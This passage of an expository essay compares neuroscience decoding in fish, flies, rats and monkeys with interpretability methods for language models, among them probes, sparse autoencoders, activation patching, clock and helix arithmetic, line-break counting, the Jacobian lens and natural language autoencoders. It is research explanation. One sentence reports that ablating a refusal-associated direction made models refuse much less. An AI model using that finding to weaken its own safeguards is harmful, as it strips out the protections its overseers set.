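Physics already had the concepts of amplitude, phase and frequency, and a short formula combines them into the distinction that the fish uses, even though no human feels the difference and ordinary language has no word for "running ahead while the amplitude falls". The fish's brain also works in fairly familiar ways. *Taking a close look at electrosensing* (Sharpee, 2016) compares how a related species processes electrical signals with how human brains process sights and sounds. The case therefore shows that people can understand a code for a sense they lack, but it is weaker evidence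 that they could understand a code whose distinctions have no short description in any human science.

The laboratory account may also leave out some of what wild fish do. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes wild fish that kept small differences in frequency. Differences of this kind trigger the response in the laboratory, where researchers usually hold the fish still. Some context that restrained fish lack seems to affect how wild fish use the information.

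### Codes in the shape of a ring and a torus

Some representations are visible only in the joint activity of many neurons. Electric fish signal to each other with chirps, which are brief rises in the frequency of their electric discharge. A chirp stimulates the receiving fish's skin differently depending on when it falls within the beat, the interference pattern between the two fish's electric fields. *Stimulus background influences phase invariant coding by correlated neural activity* describes earlier recordings in which the responses of single receptor neurons also varied with this timing. But the neurons' spike trains became more correlated with each other whenever a chirp occurred, regardless of its timing.

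In other cases, the geometric shape of the activity hints at what it represents. Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, recorded from fruit flies walking on a ball in virtual reality. They studied neurons whose branches tile a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. A single bump of activity moves around this ring as the fly turns. The robot's two stored numbers also lie on a circle, but the fly's circle is visible under a microscope. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* shows how other neurons, which signal the fly's turning speed, push the bump around the ring in darkness.

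In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) overwrote this representation in tethered, flying flies by using light to activate neurons at a chosen place on the ring. As the new bump formed, the old one faded. When they switched off the light, the new bump settled at a normal strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly, without jumping to distant places. This fits a circuit in which neighbouring neurons excite each other and all of them compete through inhibition. Theorists had proposed such circuits, called ring attractors, long before.

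The artificial bump did not significantly disturb the flies' behaviour, so the experiment shows that the circuit maintains the heading signal but not that the fly steers by it. Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal*, studied steering in walking flies that were keeping to a fixed bearing. When they rotated the activity on the ring, the flies turned in the direction that would bring it back to its earlier position. Mussells Pires, Abbott and Maimon, in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, describe a circuit that compares the fly's heading with its goal and produces a signal to steer left or right, much as the magnetic robot's steering circuit does.

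Grid cells are neurons in the brains of rats and other mammals that help to track where the animal is. Each fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same group, or module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation but shifted positions, so the activity of the whole module repeats each time the animal moves one step along the pattern. If $u$ and $v$ count steps in two directions of the pattern, 60 degrees apart, then two angles describe the state of the module:

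$$\phi_1 = 2\pi u \bmod 2\pi, \qquad \phi_2 = 2\pi v \bmod 2\pi.$$

The positions (0.25, 0.5) and (3.25, 7.5) give the same two angles and so the same activity. The activity of one module therefore doesn't determine which repetition of the pattern the animal is in. Since both angles wrap around, the possible states form the surface of a doughnut, or torus.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in recordings from three rats. They treated a module's activity at each moment, such as the firing rates of 149 cells, as a point in a space with one dimension per cell. They reduced this space to six dimensions, grew a ball around each point, and recorded which holes appeared and how long each lasted before the balls filled it. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six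 modules had exactly these long-lasting features while the rats foraged in an open arena, and none of 1,000 shuffled versions of each module's data produced features that lasted as long.

The torus remained when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, although the track distorted the patterns of individual cells. It also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rats were not moving about and had no landmarks to see. In five of the six modules, a cell's activity in the open arena depended more closely on position on the torus than on position in the room. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also found the torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still, a one-dimensional task.

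Researchers cannot tell from the shape alone what the activity represents or how the circuit works. Any two independent angles form a torus, and researchers know that this one concerns location because they also tracked the animals. Gardner and colleagues take their results as support for a two-dimensional version of the fly's ring attractor, but a simpler, one-dimensional network also produced a torus in the simulations of *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) add that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in making the torus appear. Small shifts in spike timing, of about 100 milliseconds, hardly affected the torus, but larger shifts did.

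### Driving visual neurons with a model

Echo delay and heading already had names, but many neurons in the middle stages of primate vision respond to combinations of curves, textures and colours that are hard to put into words. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed that researchers can still learn enough about such neurons to control them, at least partly.

The researchers studied V4, an area of the monkey brain that processes images after edges are detected and before objects are recognized. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses their recordings, describes the set-up. Three monkeys viewed 640 greyscale pictures of objects, such as boats and chairs, on unrelated backgrounds. For each recording site, the researchers built a model that predicted the site's firing from the internal activity of AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify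 images. They then adjusted the pixels of an image until the models predicted very high activity at one site, or high activity at one site and low activity at the others.

When the monkeys saw these images, many of the targeted sites fired more than they had for any of the natural pictures. Some images were also designed to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and these worked, though imperfectly. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes such experiments as a way to gather causal evidence. They also test the model hard, because it had to predict responses to images unlike those it was built on. But the researchers controlled the neurons only through what the monkeys saw, so the results do not show what the rest of the brain does with this activity.

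Work from 2025 and 2026 examines such neurons in more detail. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* searches for effective images without a model of the neuron. A program shows a monkey a batch of images, scores each by one neuron's firing rate, and generates the next batch from the best. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* examines which changes to a mouse neuron's preferred image leave the neuron's response high. Varied images still drove each neuron well. Images that were closer to the preferred one pixel by pixel, but differed from it in random ways, produced on average only 55% as much activity as these. Such a neuron therefore responds to something more specific than general resemblance to one picture.

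*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses computer models of monkey neurons to find the images that excite each neuron most and least. For many neurons in V4, the least exciting images also had a coherent structure, such as a different arrangement of contours or another texture. A label based only on what excites a neuron would omit this second structure. In all this work, researchers can find the images that drive a neuron more easily than they can find a phrase to describe them. They can identify and manipulate the neural state while their interpretation of it remains rough, and the model they use to do so is also a neural network whose internal states are hard to interpret.

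### Whether the brain uses what researchers decode

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents. They focus mainly on human brain scans. A researcher shows a person two kinds of picture and trains a classifier, much like the probes used on neural networks, to tell the resulting scans apart. If the classifier does better than chance on new scans, the scans contain some information about the pictures. But the classifier will use any difference it can detect, whether or not the brain uses it.

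Decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to what a brain region represents. Most cells in MT, a region specialised for visual motion, respond to particular directions, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study, a classifier identified motion correctly 86% of the time from activity in the primary visual cortex and only 65% of the time from activity in MT. Decoding can also fail to detect information that a region represents strongly. Scans of certain patches of monkey cortex did not reveal whose face the animal was looking at, although recordings from single neurons show that these patches strongly represent the face's identity.

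Linking decoded information to behaviour helps show whether the brain uses it. In another study, people judged the shapes of objects, and two brain regions contained information about the correct category. When people answered incorrectly, that information disappeared from only one of the regions, which suggests that their answers depended on that region. Ritchie and colleagues still think this is not enough, because activity can correlate with behaviour without being in a format that later stages of processing can use. They prefer a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, people respond faster to pictures whose activity patterns lie further from the boundary between two categories, as a standard theory of decisions predicts.

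The neuroscientist Romain Brette raised a broader objection in 2019, in *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* An experimenter who varies only one property will find neurons that seem to encode it, even if their responses also depend on many things the experiment held constant. The brain itself has only the spikes, without the experimenter's knowledge of the stimulus. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* similarly argues that the amount of information in a signal depends on how a receiver decodes it.

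The bat research is open to this objection. Researchers have studied the mustached bat's auditory cortex "primarily from the perspective of *echolocation*", according to *Conjugating time and frequency*. In the 1990s, Kevin Ohlemiller, Jagmeet Kanwal and Suga found that the delay neurons also respond to combinations of sounds in the bats' social calls, so "target at 1 metre" is at best an incomplete description of what such a neuron represents. The torus depends less on the experimenter's choice of variable, since it appears in the activity itself, even during sleep. But Gardner and colleagues still had to pick out the grid cells before they could look for it.

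Perturbation experiments answer part of the objection. The drug impaired the bats' judgements of delay but not of frequency, which showed that the delay area contributes to a specific ability and not just to brain function in general. It did not show that the bat uses the area in the way the map suggests, since damaging a component can disrupt a task for many reasons. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point by applying such methods to a simple microprocessor. Setting a state to a chosen value is more informative, because the decoding then predicts a particular behaviour and not just worse performance. In the fly, moving the bump makes the animal turn in the predicted direction. Such experiments are hard in most brains. The fly's heading neurons form a small, orderly ring that a beam of light can target, but an experimenter would have to control hundreds of cells at once to set a chosen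 position on a rat's torus.

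## How do researchers work out what a neural network represents?

Researchers can set a chosen state far more easily in an artificial network than in a rat's brain, but they still have to find out which states matter and what they mean. Their methods differ in how much a researcher must already know about what the network represents.

### Probes and their labels

A probe requires someone to choose a property in advance and label examples with it. To test whether a model represents the evenness of numbers, a researcher feeds in many numbers, records the activation $h$ for each, and labels each one even or odd. A training procedure then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that the score

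$$w \cdot h + b$$

is positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones. If the score also has the right sign for new numbers, the activations carry the information in a form that is easy to read. As with the robot's maintenance record, the model might still not use it.

Labels also limit what a probe can find. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most research of this kind starts from a property people have already specified, such as sentiment or truth, and looks for it inside the model. Researchers can choose the wrong property even in a simple task. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model decides where to break a line of text. They made little progress at first, partly because they did not know to separate the number of characters typed so far from the width of the line.

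### Features without labels

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in a very large collection of activations, and a training procedure searches for a set of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ from which it can approximately rebuild each activation, using only a few of them at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Each direction is a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. There can be far more features than numbers in an activation because the directions may overlap. Networks, at least in toy models, can also store information in overlapping directions, which is one reason single neurons are often hard to interpret.

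The features have no names at first, so a person or another language model usually reads the passages in which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. Gurnee and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder with 10 million features and found dozens that were vaguely related to line breaks. They could not tell these apart by reading examples, and understood them only after testing them on artificial texts with controlled line lengths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the study on openly available models, reports that automatic labels often miss what such features do in counting. So although researchers no longer have to guess the property beforehand, the interpretation still depends on the concepts of whoever names the feature. Critics also question how much these features leave out.

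### Changing a state and tracing its effects

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe or a sparse autoencoder finds by copying an activation from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching. Suppose a model correctly completes "23 + 45 =" with 68. A researcher stores the activation at "23", runs the model on "61 + 45 =", and replaces the activation at "61" with the stored one. If the answer moves from 106 towards 68, the stored activation carried information about the first number that the model uses to produce its answer. The researcher can also copy only part of the activation, such as a single direction, to narrow down where the information lies.

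In ablation, researchers remove a state, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what the model can no longer do. In steering, they push a state in a chosen direction. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. With each intervention, researchers change a state and measure how the model's behaviour changes, which can be enough to identify the state without interpreting it.

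Researchers can trace a longer chain of causes with an attribution graph. They run the model on one prompt, express its activations as features, and map which features raised or lowered others on the way to the predicted token. The graph can suggest what the model computed and what information it used. But it describes only that prompt and depends on the quality of the features, so researchers still have to check its main links by intervening in the model.

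In geometric analysis, researchers record a network's activations for a series of related inputs, such as every number from 0 to 99, and study the shape they form together. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the activations differ most, and Fourier analysis finds patterns that repeat at regular intervals, such as every ten numbers. The result may be a line, a circle or a more complicated curve. The shape can suggest how the network computes, since a simple operation such as a rotation might turn one activation pattern into another.

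### A network that adds by turning

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these methods to explain how one small network works. The network was a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and blocks of neurons then process it. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these quickly, and after about 10,000 passes through them it became almost perfect on the other pairs.

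A clock does the same kind of arithmetic with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn and another 90, and 90 degrees is 3. The network also turns numbers into angles, but like the magnetic robot it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. It therefore cannot simply add the stored values, and has to combine them by the rules

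$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 8 and 7 on the clock, the cosine of the summed angles is (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the sine is (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5), or about 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

The network uses five such clocks at once. On each, the number $a$ has the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. When $k$ is 14, adding 1 to a number turns the hand by about 45 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

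$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each clock. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single clock would leave some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high has a cosine of 0.998, but with $k = 35$ its cosine is −0.99. If all five clocks had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

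The researchers first suspected something like this when they saw that activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. They then examined the weights and found that the last step, from the neurons to the scores, relied almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each clock. The predicted cosine or sine of the sum explained 93 to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity along these directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula that involved only one of the clocks.

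They also tested the account by intervening on the network. When they replaced the activity of those 433 neurons with values from the formulas, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously damaged performance, but removing any other frequency did not. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%, presumably because the rest was mostly noise. The formulas can stand in for part of the network, which is good evidence that the account is faithful.

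*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Nanda's group could not isolate the exact operation the network uses to carry out the trigonometric rules. Other small transformers solve the same task by a different method, which researchers named the Pizza algorithm, so the clock account does not hold for every network that solves it.

### Numbers on a helix

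Nobody trained ordinary language models specifically to add on a circle, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found a related code in three of them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers below 100, these models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Their activations for a number $a$ fit a combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

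With a single value of $T$, this would be an ordinary helix, shaped like a spiral staircase. The direction repeats with every turn while the height keeps increasing. On the circle with $T = 10$, numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 37, lie at the same angle. The circle with $T = 2$ separates even from odd numbers.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers patched in the fitted helix instead of the real activation. In GPT-J, patching in the real activation for the first number raised the model's raw score for the correct sum by up to 8.34, and patching in the helix raised it by up to 7.21. A summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix, chosen only to capture the most variation, raised it by up to 6.13, and a polynomial by up to 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work. But on three other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5,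 the helix did worse than the summary, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J uses the helices. Attention heads in the middle layers copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, neurons in the next few layers build a helix for $a + b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons are enough to complete 80% of the sums. Helix-based formulas for these neurons' inputs preserved roughly three-quarters of the neurons' performance. As with the smaller network, the researchers could not find the exact operation that combines the two helices.

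A pattern that repeats at regular intervals is, on its own, weak evidence of what a network represents. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained a transformer and an older type of network, an LSTM, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10, but a linear probe predicted the last digit no better than chance from the LSTM and did well on the transformer. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit differed so much in the relevant directions that the differences obscured the pattern.

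Even a clean geometric shape in a model's representations can suggest the wrong mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, which would suggest moving halfway round. When the researchers patched the internal sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched the sum from the months question into "6 + 8 =", it tended to answer 14 and never gave a month.

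The same patching helped explain some of Llama's mistakes. In 63% of the interventions on month questions that Llama got wrong, it had still computed the right sum, so the error arose when it converted the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The model does represent months in a circle, but at the token where it combines the two inputs, researchers could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until several layers after the addition.

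### How a model counts characters

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a task people do by eye. The model receives tokens, which are not marked with their lengths, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. In their main example, the line has reached 42 characters of about 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. The model correctly starts a new line.

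An attribution graph for this prompt linked features for the position in the line and the width of the previous line to features for the space remaining. The features for the space remaining combined with features for the coming word to produce the line break. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for position, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

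The ten features turned out to be pieces of one curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. In those six dimensions the averages form a twisting curve, part of which looks like a helix. A linear probe could predict the count very accurately ($R^2 = 0.985$), even though the model stores it along a curve. Unlike a straight line, the curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable without making some activations enormous.

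The model stores the line width on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate the two curves relative to each other, so that the state for a given count lines up with the state for a slightly larger width. These heads therefore respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. A single head would respond about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. Finally, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary ranked a true line end above another position about 91% of the time.

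Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the aluminium example, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that stood for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The researchers also used their account to create an equivalent of an optical illusion for the model. Some of the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, without changing the line's length, disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, but several others associated with code also disrupted the prediction. Someone who knew only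 that the model was good at breaking lines would have had no reason to expect "@@" to have this effect.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also tested the shapes by training Llama-3.1-8B to bring its internal states closer to the ideal circles or helix, without training it on the correct outputs. Its accuracy on an extended set of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary training on the answers. Its average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, but ordinary training reduced it further, to 4.6.

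These gains suggest that the shapes are involved in how the model solves the tasks. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy on months rose just from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain. The training had evidently changed something important besides the circles.

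### Familiar quantities in an unfamiliar code

People can understand how a network adds 8 and 7 by multiplying sines and cosines, or counts letters by rotating a curve in six dimensions, even though no person does it that way. They can do so because mathematicians had already described these operations. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the trigonometry in Nanda's network is only a way to carry out the simple idea of representing numbers as rotations and combining them. Researchers could see this without being able to think in the network's code themselves.

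A network's internal code may look unintelligible only because researchers have not yet found the right mathematics to describe it. For example, networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but earlier analyses found no neat pattern in how they do it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had used a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, or 3, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents on a clock with six positions. When the analysis took account of this, it revealed a simple pattern of a few frequencies in the same kind of network.

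In all these cases, however, researchers knew from the task what the network had to keep track of, whether that was a sum, a product, a month or a count. Only the format was unfamiliar, so these cases, like that of the electric fish, are weaker evidence about states for which people have no concept.

### Why complete accounts are rare

A network is much easier to explain when researchers know what quantity it represents and can vary that quantity at will. Nanda's group could check every possible input, and Gurnee's could produce texts with any line width they liked. Nobody has a comparable scale for irony or the intention to mislead. Gurnee and colleagues say their analysis of curves took researchers a lot of time and would be difficult to do correctly for concepts that can't easily be put on such a scale. Nanda and colleagues also report that their analysis took a lot of manual work, even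 though their network had only one layer.

Sparse features let researchers start without knowing what quantity the network represents, but they can make the explanation more complicated than the mechanism. In the counting study, one curve and a rotation gave a simpler description than ten features and their many interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax". They could reduce it because they had recognised the curve, which they found only after using the features to work out what to look for. Researchers do not yet have a general method for finding such simpler descriptions.

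Even their account of a narrow task is incomplete. They did not establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles uncertainty about its count. They also recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. This is sensible advice, but it means the successes so far are probably not typical of what happens in a large model.

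Some behaviours may have no simple mechanism behind them. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival view of arithmetic in language models, in which particular neurons implement many rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. They allow that a model might use the clock method alongside several others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules. They closely connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation replaces many observations with something shorter that still predicts them. An accurate account of such behaviours might be a long list of special cases, with no simple summary like the clock method.

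## Can a network's internal states be translated into words?

Using a tool that translated any activation into English would be much quicker than studying one narrow task at a time. Human translators can learn from texts that exist in two languages, but nobody has such texts for activations, so researchers need another way to decide whether a phrase matches an internal state.

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein translated messages between networks that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. For each message, they chose the English phrase that would lead a listener to the most similar beliefs about the sender's situation. This works for messages because they have a listener, which an activation inside a single network lacks. But an activation does affect what the network writes later, and another network can try to reconstruct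 it from a description. Two methods from 2026 use these facts.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words that it makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. A language model has an activation for each token of its text, and each layer adds to that activation. Slightly changing the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes the final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. These changes are roughly proportional to the original change, and a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian describes the relationship.

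A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with the use it happens to make of the state in that prompt. The researchers therefore average over a thousand prompts, over the tokens $t$ where the change could occur, and over all tokens $t'$ from there onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

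To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then rank the tokens by score. An older method, the logit lens, applies the last step directly to activations from earlier layers, which works less well because layers do not all use the same coordinates.

The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Completing it requires identifying the animal as a spider, and the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

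The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6". When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens likewise showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers.

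A single direction can also affect several kinds of answer. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less reliable across a wider range of concepts. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its states for them may not line up with the directions for the number words.

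### How much of an activation the lens can read

The researchers call the part of an activation that a few lens directions can express its J-space component. In the layers where the lens works well, about 25 directions are typically noticeably active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations (how much activations differ from one another).

Variance does not measure how many facts a state carries or how much those facts matter, so this result does not mean that people can put at most a tenth of a model's information into words. The small verbalizable part has a large effect on reasoning. To show this, the researchers found directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the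 answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from entering the J-space in later layers.

But the rest of the activation also carries information. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state while it read a Spanish passage. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The information that guided its writing must have been somewhere the swap did not change.

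In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words Sonnet 4.5 was about to output. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage, but it became much worse at translating, writing sonnets and answering multi-step questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell almost to zero with the strongest version of the removal.

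People can understand at least some of the states that the lens misses, but they have to do so by studying the states' geometry and intervening on them rather than by reading a list of words. When a model wrapped text at a fixed width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping number directions did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, the lens showed numbers, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues had already decoded the line length in another Claude model by finding the curve on which the model stores it.

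The lens also misses some things that English can express. Each direction stands for a single token, although many concepts take several to express, and the readouts are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network. A list of words also shows little about how they relate. A reader who saw "Alice", "Bob", "lent" and "book" in the list wouldn't know who had lent the book to whom.

### Asking questions about an activation

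An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. Researchers insert the activation into the oracle's input and ask, for example, what language the original text was in. To train the oracle, they need activations for which they already know the answers. They might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to report the topic from those activations alone.

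Like a probe, an oracle must be trained on examples whose right answers somebody already knows. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an unrelated explanation about how memorable brand names are. The researchers note that their training data was narrow, which probably made both problems worse.

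### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without labels or questions. Fraser-Taliente's group at Anthropic built it from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation and $\hat h$ the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the loss

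$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

The researchers report how well this works as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

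Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when they are given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers start with a warm-up. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a model would need to be "thinking about" there to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the descriptions. After the warm-up, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

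After the warm-up, the two copies train together without any descriptions written by humans or Claude. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild it more accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm-up. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

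The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. But in tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain, the descriptions became more informative as training progressed. The descriptions also led to discoveries that the researchers could check. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

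### Changing a planned rhyme

Researchers can also edit an NLA's description and test whether the edit changes the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Jack Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that Opus 4.6 does the same.

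In the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may matter more at another layer, or the model may spread it over several tokens.

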